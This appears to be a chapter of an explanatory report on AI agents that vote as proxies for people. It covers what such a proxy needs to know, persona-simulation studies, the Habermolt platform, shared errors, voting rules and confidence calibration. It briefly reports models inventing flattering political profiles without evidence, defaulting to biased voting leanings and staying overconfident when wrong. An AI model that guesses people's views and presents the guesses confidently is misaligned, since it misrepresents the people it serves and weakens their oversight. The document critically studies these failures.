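A more modest defence keeps preferences but doesn't require them to rank everything. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* takes this position and lets an AI use several scores for each outcome instead of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept similar models and agree that a single score is often adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Many votes in a housing cooperative are probably like this. If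 the member can easily weigh the price of a boiler against the risk of a cold winter, a simple model of her preferences will do. But she might have no ranking between her neighbours' privacy and their safety, and then the proxy couldn't find one, however many of her earlier votes it had.

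## What would the AI need to know about a person?

Past votes don't show a person's reasons, so a proxy needs other information about her. Many voters already give some of it to a voting advice application, an online questionnaire that lists the candidates whose answers are closest to theirs. About 20% of eligible Swiss voters used one called Smartvote in the 2019 and 2023 national elections, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025). In Denmark, the news outlet Altinget has published such questionnaires since 2001.

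### Scoring agreement

*Hidden Distances* (2026) describes how the Danish application calculates a match. On each question, a voter and a candidate can be between 0 and 4 points apart. The program adds up these distances, subtracts the total from the largest total possible, and divides the result by that largest total. Smartvote also lets voters give a question a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, and it gives unanswered questions a weight of 0. Adding such weights to the Danish calculation gives:

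match = 1 − Σ w|v − c| / (4 Σ w)

Here v is the voter's answer to a question, c is the candidate's, w is the weight, and Σ means that we add up the results for all the questions. Suppose the housing cooperative is electing a board member, and the candidates are Farah and Goran. Everyone rates four statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Weight | Member | Farah | Goran |
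|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board should repair things before they break | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The service charge should stay as low as possible | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Part of the garden should become parking | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Owners should be free to let flats to tourists | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If every question counts equally, Goran matches the member better, by 81% to 75%. With her weights, Farah leads by 78% to 75%.

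The result also depends on how far apart the developer places the answers. If the developer moves moderate answers closer to the extremes, from 1 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, Goran leads again, 74% to 72%. Smartvote uses straight-line distance, which squares each difference, so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones with the same total. A voter who sees only the final percentages can't tell that these choices put one candidate ahead.

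### What the questionnaire leaves out

The questionnaire records the member's positions and how much each one matters to her. A proxy that didn't know her position on the garden might assume she wants parking there because she owns a car. A proxy that didn't know how important each position is to her would vote for Goran. But the questionnaire has no place for several other kinds of information.

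The AI would need to know a person's factual beliefs as well as her concerns. Suppose a woman worries about bicycle thefts. A proxy that knew only this would probably vote for a camera at the front door. But if she believes the thief lives in the building and uses the back door, she would vote against the camera.

In the matching formula, enough agreement on other questions can outweigh any disagreement, but some people have principles they won't compromise. Suppose the board wants to display the names of members who are behind with their payments, and expects this to cut everyone's charge by 10%. The member wants lower charges but would never vote to shame a neighbour. A proxy that only added up costs and benefits might vote for the plan. Before weighing those, the proxy should check whether a proposal violates a principle she won't compromise.

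She relies on people she trusts on some questions. She has no opinion of her own about rewiring the building, but she would vote for it because a retired electrician who lives on her staircase supports it. A proxy given only her dislike of higher charges would vote against it.

Her loyalties may also depend on the situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that a fixed description misses how a situation brings out one identity, such as parent, rather than another. If she has a small child and plays the violin, her vote on quiet hours may depend on whether the proposal mentions bedtime or music practice. The paper also offers a proof that no fixed description can reproduce how a person differs from her group's typical response. The proof relies on two assumptions, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' interviews, which improved predictions far more than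 demographic details did.

The AI would also need to know the person's attitude to risk. A fixed-price heating contract would cost each household 1,000 euros a year. A variable one would cost 800 euros in four years out of five and 1,500 in the other, an average of 940. A proxy that chose the lowest average cost would vote for the variable contract, but a member with no savings might prefer to pay an average of 60 euros more a year to avoid a 1,500-euro bill.

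The proxy also has to know how she compromises. She wanted to spread the boiler charge over two years, but the ballot offers only the full increase or nothing. Some people would accept the increase as the nearest option, and others would vote no in the hope of a better one. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* criticises systems that collect only individual preferences, such as algorithms that assign students to schools, and calls for more expressive forms of participation.

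She would sometimes want to abstain, for example if her cousin's firm applied to repair the roof and she had a conflict of interest. If her proxy had been told that she favours early repairs, but not that she abstains in such cases, it would vote to hire the firm.

Finally, she has to say what the proxy should do when she changes her mind. She opposed dogs in the building for five years, but last month she wrote that a neighbour's puppy had won her over. A proxy that counted her posts for and against dogs would vote to keep the ban. She might want her latest statement to replace the older ones at once, or only after she has held the new view for a few months.

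A proxy doesn't need all of this for every vote. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) points out that one missing trait can lead an AI to the opposite answer even if it simulates the person accurately otherwise. It recommends starting from the question and working out which relevant facts are missing, rather than collecting a complete description in advance. For the camera vote, the missing fact is her belief about the thief, and her personality hardly matters.

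### Ways to store the information

Developers can give a model this information in several formats:

| Format | What it preserves | What it loses | Can she read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | Her circumstances, such as age and income | Most of what distinguishes her from similar people | Yes, but a correct description still says little about her |
| Past answers as examples | Her actual choices, including unusual ones | Her reasons, unless she gave them | Yes, one answer at a time |
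| Value profile | Her main concerns, in a few sentences | Exceptions and details | Yes, very easily |
| Interview transcript | Reasons, experiences and doubts in her own words | Subjects that nobody raised | Yes, but it is long, and she has to add corrections as notes |
| Editable memory file | Her instructions, limits and dated changes of mind | Anything that nobody wrote down | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights | Patterns from more text than a prompt can hold | The link between a statement and the votes it influenced | No, a developer has to retrain the model |

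A proxy can combine several of these formats, as Event Horizon's agents already do.

### How much demographics explain

Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, gave 124 Americans a two-hour survey with 141 questions. They then had LLMs answer 72 multiple-choice questions as each person, and varied what the models knew about that person. GPT-4o's results were:

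| Information about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 20.5% |
| Demographic details | 35.1% |
| Demographic details and personal narratives | 37.7% |
| Demographic details and personality traits | 38.6% |
| All of these, plus social habits | 39.7% |
| Personal narratives and personality traits only | 39.7% |

Once the model had a person's narratives and traits, demographic details added nothing to its accuracy. But even the fullest description improved accuracy by less than five points over demographic details alone. The survey covered personality, values, work and creativity, with no separate section on factual beliefs or absolute limits, so these results can't show how much information about those two would help a proxy.

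The researchers also checked whether people with similar demographics gave similar answers. The correlation was only 0.13, so demographics explained less than 2% of the variation in how closely two people's answers resembled each other. When GPT-4o had only demographic details, the link was about twice as strong in its simulated answers as in people's real ones. A proxy built this way would cast the cooperative member's votes too much like those of other women of her age and income.

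Models can also get group differences backwards. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated groups differed in the same direction as the real ones in only 49 of 110 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 51. On one environmental question, 53% of real people aged 60 and over chose a position that 32% of their simulated counterparts chose.

The highest exact-match score in Venkit and colleagues' main results, 43.4%, came from descriptions that an LLM had partly filled in by guessing, but these descriptions were worse at reproducing the pattern of highs and lows in a person's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) avoids model-written descriptions because part of the predictability would come from coherence the model had added. The cooperative member should therefore check any profile an LLM writes about her, especially if it makes her views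 seem more consistent than they are.

### Past answers and value profiles

A value profile is a short text describing what a person cares about. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared such profiles with demographic details and with past answers. One LLM read some of a person's ratings and wrote a profile of the values that might explain them. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the rest of that person's ratings. The four largest datasets covered American political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements.

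The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the model's surprise at the person's real answers. Surprise is high when the model gave the real answer a low probability:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the real answer)

information = average surprise without the description − average surprise with it

Suppose a model with no information about the member gives her real answer a probability of 50%, so its surprise is 1 bit. With her past answers, the probability rises to 80% and the surprise falls to 0.32 bits, so those answers supplied 0.68 bits of information. With a value profile instead, the probability is 70% and the surprise is 0.51 bits, so the profile supplied 0.49 bits, 72% as much as her past answers did.

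In the study, a person's past answers were the most informative, and the best profiles preserved over 70% of that information on all four datasets. Demographic details usually added little, except on political opinions, where they were more informative than the profiles because they included party affiliation. A voting proxy should therefore know which party, if any, a person supports.

A profile is useful mainly because the member can correct it. Her profile might say that she values prevention and shared spaces but worries about neighbours who can't afford higher charges. When the researchers changed the meaning of a profile, the predictions changed accordingly, so her edits could change her proxy's votes. Past answers would probably predict her votes better, but she would have to read many of them to find out what the proxy had learned.

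A profile of the member's political views may also do little more than assign her to one of a few types. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups, gave each group one shared profile, and could predict political opinions about as well as with a separate profile for each person. The shared profiles lost much more information on hate speech and moral judgements.

### Interviews and fine-tuning

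*InterviewSim* (Li, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on the same people, using 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, with an average of 11.5 hours of material per person. The models could use the oldest 80% of each person's interviews, then answered questions from the newest 20%. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 imitated the 100 people with the most material, and three other LLMs judged its answers against what those people had said.

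When GPT-4.1 had only a person's name, 19.9% of its answers contradicted known facts about that person, according to Claude, one of the judges. The figure was 20.1% with a Wikipedia profile, 14.9% with the person's 100 past answers most relevant to each question, and 12.4% with 1,000 past answers in chronological order. The other judges' figures differed, but were also lower with 1,000 answers than with a name alone.

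In one comparison, relevance mattered more than quantity. GPT-4.1's responses were closer in content to the person's real ones when it had ten relevant past answers than when it had 100 chosen at random (3.46 against 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5). For the boiler vote, the member's proxy might therefore do better with ten posts about repairs and charges than with a hundred chosen at random.

The researchers also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, separately for each of the 100 people. Compared with the same model with 100 past answers in its prompt, the fine-tuned versions matched people's personalities better (77.8% against 74.8%), but more of their answers contradicted the facts (16.6% against 13.8%). They also did better on multiple-choice questions about facts from the interviews (79.0% against 75.4%), so Li and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning captures how people communicate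 but not what they know seems too strong. Still, for a proxy, avoiding such contradictions matters more than sounding like the person.

These results may overstate how well a proxy would work for an ordinary person. The models had probably learned about many of these public figures in training, and contradictions were more common when the researchers included people with fewer interviews. Answers about motivations and values contradicted the record less than 3.5% of the time, but statements about values are often too vague to contradict easily. The researchers also didn't test whether the models could predict how a person would vote.

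### Asking what people pay attention to

If the member lists "fairness" and "responsibility" as her values, her proxy learns little about how she would vote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes asking people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. It defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she values for its own sake.

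To build a "moral graph", researchers have a chatbot interview each participant about a particular situation and ask what they would attend to. The chatbot leaves out criteria that are only a means to an end and puts the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered about the other or balances it against something else. Each judgement becomes a link in the graph from one card to the wiser one.

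An interview about the boiler might show that the member considers which neighbours would be left without heat and who would struggle to pay, so her card would list both. If she later found a better way to balance them, such as asking whether each household could cope with the worst outcome, she could add a second card and mark it as wiser than the first. Her proxy could then judge a new proposal by something more specific than "fairness".

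Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about abortion advice, and 89.1% of participants felt well represented. This shows that people liked the process, but not that anyone could predict their votes from the cards. The researchers also designed the method to guide one AI system with the values of many people. A proxy for one person would have to use only her own judgements of what is wiser, because using other people's would move it towards the trustee standard.

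The chatbot is also designed to move the conversation beyond political slogans. If a participant says "Defund the Police", it asks about a meaningful choice they have made themselves. This may reveal what they care about, but two people with the same card could still vote differently on police funding, so a proxy also needs to know each person's political positions.

### Models that people built of themselves

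In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people build and inspect their own voting models. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each had a say in who should receive a donation. The models were simple statistical programs rather than LLMs.

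Participants first chose between two possible recipients in 40 to 50 invented cases. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago they had last received food. From these choices, the program learned a weight for each factor and scored any recipient by adding up the weighted factors:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one factor for that recipient, and each β is the weight the program learned for the participant. In a later session, participants wrote their own rules by deciding how many points each factor should earn. Some then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.

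The researchers tested both models on 50 new choices by each participant. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models were right an average of 83% of the time and the handwritten rules 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, the rules for three, and the two tied for one. All the choices involved the same few factors, which probably made them much easier to predict than votes on unrelated proposals.

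When fifteen people then chose which model better represented their beliefs, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. One man preferred his rules, although they predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should follow from principles. A proxy using the learned model would have matched his choices more often, but it would have followed his principles less closely.

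The method of asking also affected which values people expressed. When one staff member chose between pairs, she gave a lot of weight to travel time because the choices reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote rules, she emphasised income and poverty. She kept the model learned from her choices because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice. Another participant noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. *WeBuildAI* notes that many people had built their learned model last, so they may have chosen it partly because it reflected their latest thinking.

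Each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into a list of recommendations. The design left the final decision to a human dispatcher.

### A record for one resident

The components can fit into a short record. Hanna is an invented school librarian who rents a flat near a railway station. Her town is voting on whether to allow four-storey blocks of flats around the station, where the limit is now two storeys. The measure protects buildings that already have tenants, and the town would review it after five years. Her proxy has this record, and the last two columns show what would happen if one entry were different:

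| Field | Entry | Evidence | If the entry were... | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Wants lower rents and enough street parking | Twelve posts on rent, two on parking | No view on parking | For |
| Importance | Rent 2, parking 0.5 | Her ranking in an interview | Rent 1, parking 0.5 | For |
| Factual beliefs | New flats lower nearby rents | One comment, four years ago, about another town | New flats raise nearby rents | Against |
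| Absolute limits | Never force tenants out | An instruction she gave the proxy | No limits | For |
| Loyalties and trusted sources | Follows the tenants' union, which is neutral here | She often shares its advice | Follows nobody | For |
| Risk and compromise | Accepts imperfect plans if the town can undo them | She backed a bus-lane trial but opposed selling a playground | Accepts permanent changes too | For |
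| Abstaining | Abstains on votes about her school | An instruction she gave the proxy | Never abstains | For |
| Changes of mind | Her latest clear statement counts | A setting she chose | All statements count equally | For |

The proxy first checks her limits and her rule about abstaining, and neither applies. It then gives each effect a value of +1 if she would welcome it and −1 if she wouldn't, and multiplies that value by the effect's weight. Lower rents contribute 2 × 1 and scarcer parking contributes 0.5 × (−1), for a total of 1.5, so the proxy votes in favour.

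Of the eight changes in the table, only changing her factual belief reverses her vote. If she thought new flats would attract richer tenants and raise rents, the total would be −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and she would vote against.

The record should also say how confident she is. If she thinks there is a probability b that rents will fall and 1 − b that they will rise, the total is:

2b − 2(1 − b) − 0.5 = 4b − 2.5

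This is positive only if b, her confidence that new flats would lower rents, is above 62.5%. The proxy has twelve posts showing that she wants lower rents, but only one old comment about whether new flats would lower them. If she wrote only that they "might", b could easily be below 62.5%, in which case the proxy would have voted the wrong way.

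## What happens when the AI does not know your view?

Hanna's vote depended on a single old comment about how new flats affect rents. If she had never written it, the LLM could still have produced a vote and a sensible reason for it. An LLM asked for someone's opinion usually gives one, even when the prompt contains no evidence of what that person thinks.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers had a chatbot infer people's political views from its conversations with them, then asked those people to rate its accuracy. One sample reply treated an interest in health details and scientific evidence as a sign of "a practical, centrist mindset". Another said that the person had mentioned no political topics, so it had no basis for a guess. An AI proxy needs to be able to recognize when it has no basis for a guess, so that it knows to ask. But the description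 of a centrist is more appealing to read, and many people would probably see something of themselves in it.

### Where the answer comes from

When an LLM has little evidence about a person, its answer tends towards the model's default, which is often not neutral. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) asked several models, now about two years old, to vote in national elections. In the published figures, one model chose the left in 86% of its German votes and refused to choose in the other 14%. It refused 79% of the time in the French election, and never chose the right in either country. Fulay and colleagues saw votes shift towards such defaults when models judged voters' interests.

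Giving the AI a label such as "conservative" or "student" replaces its default view with a stereotype. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model given only someone's identity must first infer what people with that identity think.

Even a person's own writing may not help a model answer much more accurately for them. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs fill in a personality questionnaire as particular people, first with those people's Facebook posts and then without them. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, Gemma's average error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 when it had the posts, but it was still about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, compared with 0.2 for the most open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have described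 nearly everyone as fairly open.

These models are old, and Facebook posts may reveal little about personality. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions a great deal, so LLMs can use good evidence, but the danger is that they answer just as readily without it.

### Habermolt

Habermolt, a public website, has put agents in this position with real users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents on the site deliberate about political and social questions while their users are away. By May 2026, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

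An agent begins by interviewing its user in a casual chat, asking one question at a time. It saves whatever it considers meaningful in a plain-text memory file that the user can read and edit. It then runs on a schedule the user sets. Each time, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in each, using only the memory file. The user may not know that these deliberations exist. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

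The agents then look for a statement that the group can agree on. Each agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement, and each ranks all the proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, comparing the statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Users can change the memory file, an opinion or a ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result.

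Low and colleagues instructed each agent to write that it has no clear position if the memory file gives no clear signal. To see whether opinions still reflected individual users, they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Two texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

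| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| From an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the researchers call a substantial memory file, but a file needed only 200 characters, or two or three sentences, to qualify.

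Agents with longer files did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. In a different kind of test, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that richer descriptions of people did not consistently help models predict how supporters of different parties differ.

All this is only indirect evidence that Habermolt's agents misrepresented anyone. People who sign up for a site run by AI agents may really agree about how to govern AI, and those who sat through an interview may have had more unusual opinions to begin with. With only 33 opinions from interviews, a few unusual users could have lowered the average. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we expected. Here the right comparison is how much the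 users themselves agreed, which the researchers did not measure. They could find out by having agents write opinions from memory, then interviewing the same users on the same topics.

The platform's results share this weakness. Low and colleagues compared its winning statements with those from nine other methods, and two LLM judges rated the platform's statements the most representative. But the judges compared each statement with the agents' memory files and opinions, not with the users' own verdicts. If the agents had all defaulted to the same view, a statement repeating it would have scored well.

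### Few users correct their agents

Habermolt relies on users to catch mistakes in the opinions their agents submit to the platform. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have agreed with what their agents wrote, or may not have checked it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys suspect that people don't check their agents when the deliberation won't change anything. A binding vote would give people more reason to check, but those who delegate their vote to save time may still not check.

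To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about something their agent has done. An LLM compares each of the agent's actions with the user's memory file and chooses the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This can catch an action that contradicts the file, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong guess on a subject the file doesn't mention, because the LLM has nothing to compare the guess with.

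In 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong, about half the time after an email that pointed out a risky action. Several users toned down their agent's wording. One changed a description of AI from "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and another changed "always" to "generally". Habermolt's prompt may have caused the overly strong wording, because it requires agents to open with a clear claim and forbids words such as "however". Other users wanted to add a position that the agent had left out, and one complained that the text was too hard to understand. In 3 of the 12 exchanges, the user gave up without saving a new version.

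Most corrections also updated the memory file, so they affected the agent's future opinions. But they did not change the opinions it had already given in similar deliberations, which the user would have to find and correct one by one. The platform also can't distinguish between a user correcting a mistake and a user who has changed her mind. The older opinions need correcting too if the agent was wrong all along, but they may have been accurate when it wrote them if she has since changed her mind.

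### Why shared errors matter

If one proxy gets one vote wrong, the result will rarely change. If thousands of proxies make the same mistake, it can. Suppose that 100,000 people vote on a measure that 48% of them support. Let s be the true share of supporters, a the share of supporters whom the proxies record as opponents, and b the share of opponents whom they record as supporters:

recorded support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

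| Errors | Accuracy | Recorded support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48.0% | Fails |
| 10% of all votes, at random | 90% | 48.4% | Fails |
| 10% of opponents recorded as supporters | 94.8% | 53.2% | Passes |
| 4% of opponents recorded as supporters | 97.9% | 50.1% | Passes |

When proxies err at random, they record about 4,800 supporters as opponents and 5,200 opponents as supporters. These errors nearly cancel out, and the measure still fails. If the proxies instead record 5,200 opponents as supporters and make no other mistakes, they are more accurate, but the measure passes. Errors in one direction can reverse the result even when the proxies are right about almost 98% of people.

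Random errors are unlikely to change the result here only because the electorate is large. If there were 100 voters, with 48 in favor and 52 against, the same 10% error rate would give the measure about a one in four chance of passing.

LLMs seem to err in the same direction, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did on taxes for healthcare. Letting people choose models from different companies might not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the correlation may be because some questions are harder for everybody. Forecasting events also differs from predicting what people think.

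*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) points out that running the same model many times and taking the majority answer does not correct a mistake the model makes in every run. It also illustrates how 85% accuracy for individuals and an error of only 3 points in the overall result can hide a 14-point error for one group of voters. The benefits can also be uneven. When Gudiño-Rosero had agents representing lawmakers deliberate, the agents' statements covered a wider range of views than official party communications, but mainly for parties of the left and centre.

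### Voting rules that withstand random errors

When a ballot has more than two options, the voting rule affects how much prediction errors change the result. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule that would usually give the same result from predicted rankings as from people's true ones. They studied a food-donation system like the one in *WeBuildAI*.

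They assumed that a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from the true one:

probability of a predicted ranking = φᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for worse predictors, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this assumption, a proxy often swaps two options that a person ranks next to each other but rarely swaps her favourite with her least favourite.

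Suppose 52 members of a cooperative rank three options A, B, C and another 48 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 52 to 48. If φ is 1/9, the proxies have a 10% chance of swapping neighbouring options. They will put B above A for about five of the 52, but A above B for only about one of the 48, because those 48 members rank C between B and A. B then beats A by about 52 to 48. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, would choose A from the true rankings and usually B from the predicted ones.

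With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Under this rule, by contrast, B wins on both the true rankings, by 148 points to 104, and the predicted ones, by about 142 to 104. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options have average scores far enough apart, the chance that random errors reverse them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules based on pairwise majorities, including Schulze, can reverse two options even when the true majority is large.

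The Borda count, however, chooses B whether or not the proxies make mistakes, so an organisation that adopts it for its resistance to errors may also change who wins. Random errors are not always fair under other systems either. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) found that random counting errors on ranked ballots did more harm to candidates who depend on voters' later preferences than to those who depend on first preferences.

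Kahng and colleagues' proof doesn't cover shared bias, because it assumes that errors scatter around each person's true ranking. If every proxy moves the same option up two places, the Borda count adds up the extra points. On a yes-or-no question, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so it offers no extra protection.

### When should the proxy ask?

A proxy can avoid many of these errors by asking the person. But an agent that casts all of a member's votes, as Buterin proposed, would save her little time if it asked about every one. A reasonable rule is to ask when the proxy is unsure and the issue matters:

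ask if (1 − confidence) × stake > cost of attention

Confidence is the probability that the proxy's prediction is right. The stake is how much the person would give up to avoid a wrong vote, and the burden is how much effort it takes her to answer the proxy's question. The stake and the burden must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of her time.

Suppose the cooperative member's proxy is 70% confident that she would vote for the boiler. She would spend an hour to prevent a wrong vote, and reading a summary and answering would take her ten minutes. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the proxy should ask. The next ballot is about the colour of the bicycle shed. The proxy is only 55% confident, but she would spend only five minutes to prevent a wrong vote, and answering would take three. The expected loss is 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 minutes, so the proxy should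 not ask, even though it is less confident about her view of the shed than of the boiler.

The rule assumes her answer will be right, but people's answers vary. If she misreports her underlying view 11% of the time, as in the earlier example with 80% retest agreement, asking reduces the chance of a wrong vote from 30% to 11%. The gain on the boiler is then (0.30 − 0.11) × 60, or about 11 minutes, which is only just worth the interruption. A short summary of the engineer's survey might improve her answer but would add reading time.

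The stake is harder to set in a large electorate. If each person counted only the chance that her own vote would decide the result, the stake would be close to zero for all 100,000 voters. No proxy would then ask its voter, and an error shared by many proxies could reverse the result without anyone having a reason to check. The organisation therefore needs its own check. It could ask a random 1,000 people how they would vote and compare their answers with their proxies' votes. In the example with 53.2% recorded support, it would find about 52 opponents recorded as supporters and no supporters recorded as opponents. It could then stop the automatic vote on that question and ask everyone.

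### Does the AI know when it is guessing?

The asking rule works only if the proxy's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose it reports 85% for the boiler but is right in only 70% of such cases. The expected loss appears to be 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes, less than the ten minutes she would need to answer, so the proxy votes without asking.

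*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on real people's reactions. Readers can like or dislike one another's comments on the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu. The researchers gave small LLMs between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions and had the models predict the next one. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer.

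They summarised the results as expected calibration error. To calculate it, they divided the predictions into ten groups by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, so a score of zero means that confidence matched accuracy in every group.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
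|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was less accurate than a simple count of the reader's past likes, and almost as confident when wrong as when right. The asking rule would have been nearly useless with it, because its confidence hardly showed which answers needed checking. A smaller version of the same model was less accurate but better calibrated, so accuracy and calibration don't necessarily improve together.

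Fine-tuning on the reactions of 3,247 other readers almost eliminated the calibration error, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 0.66. A calibrated proxy's confidence scores indicate roughly how often it will be wrong, but not always on which votes. The fine-tuned model had also learned from more than 57,000 examples of the task it would perform, and the cooperative has no comparable record of its members' votes. Calibration on comments about the news may not carry over to votes about boilers.

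Larger commercial models are harder to check. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time without fine-tuning, but Schwager and colleagues could not measure its calibration because they had no access to its probabilities. A developer can ask such a model to state its confidence in words, but general tests suggest that the answer may reveal little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and that they were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's.

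A separate statistical program can do better. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), an LLM only picks out observations about a person, and the program decides how much each one should change the estimate of her personality. The system gave a range of possible answers meant to contain the true one at least 90% of the time, and the ranges did so in 92% to 98% of cases. A voting proxy could use the same method and ask the person for her view whenever the range included both "for" and "against".

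In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested a rule for when an AI should ask a person instead of answering for them, using 88 paid online survey takers. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details and their answers to three surveys, then predicted 43 further answers on subjects such as immigration, crime and health. It answered for the person when its confidence was above 75% and otherwise left the question to them.

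The twins answered 51.1% of the questions. On a 7-point scale, their predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points on the questions they answered and 1.22 points overall, which implies about 1.48 points on the questions they left to the person. So confidence helped separate more accurate predictions from less accurate ones. But an error of nearly one point can still lead to the wrong vote on a yes-or-no question. The researchers chose the 75% threshold because it worked well in practice, so it might work less well on new questions. Only 5.7% of participants fully trusted the system, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions.

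### Asking, abstaining or voting anyway

Some people won't answer in time, so the proxy also needs a rule for whether to abstain or vote on its best guess. For one person, a guess can be better than abstaining. If the proxy is right 60% of the time, over 100 ballots it adds 60 votes to her side and 40 to the other, a net gain of 20. But when thousands of proxies guess from the same default, their errors don't cancel out.

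Suppose 480 people in a town support a plan and 520 oppose it. As in the earlier example about silence, 30% of supporters and 10% of opponents have posted about it. The proxies vote correctly for these 196 people. For the other 804, the proxies' only evidence is that most of the posts they have seen favour the plan.

| What the proxies do for the 804 | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote anyway | 948 | 52 | 95% |
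| Abstain | 144 | 52 | 73% |
| Ask, and abstain for the half who don't reply | 312 | 286 | 52% |
| Ask, and everyone replies | 480 | 520 | 48% |

The plan should fail, but it passes in every case except the last. Abstaining reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the people who have posted are not typical of the town. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to reply, about 70% of the silent people would have to answer for the plan to fail. Abstention at least lets the town see that the result reflects only 196 people's views, whereas the record shows full turnout and a landslide when the proxies vote anyway.

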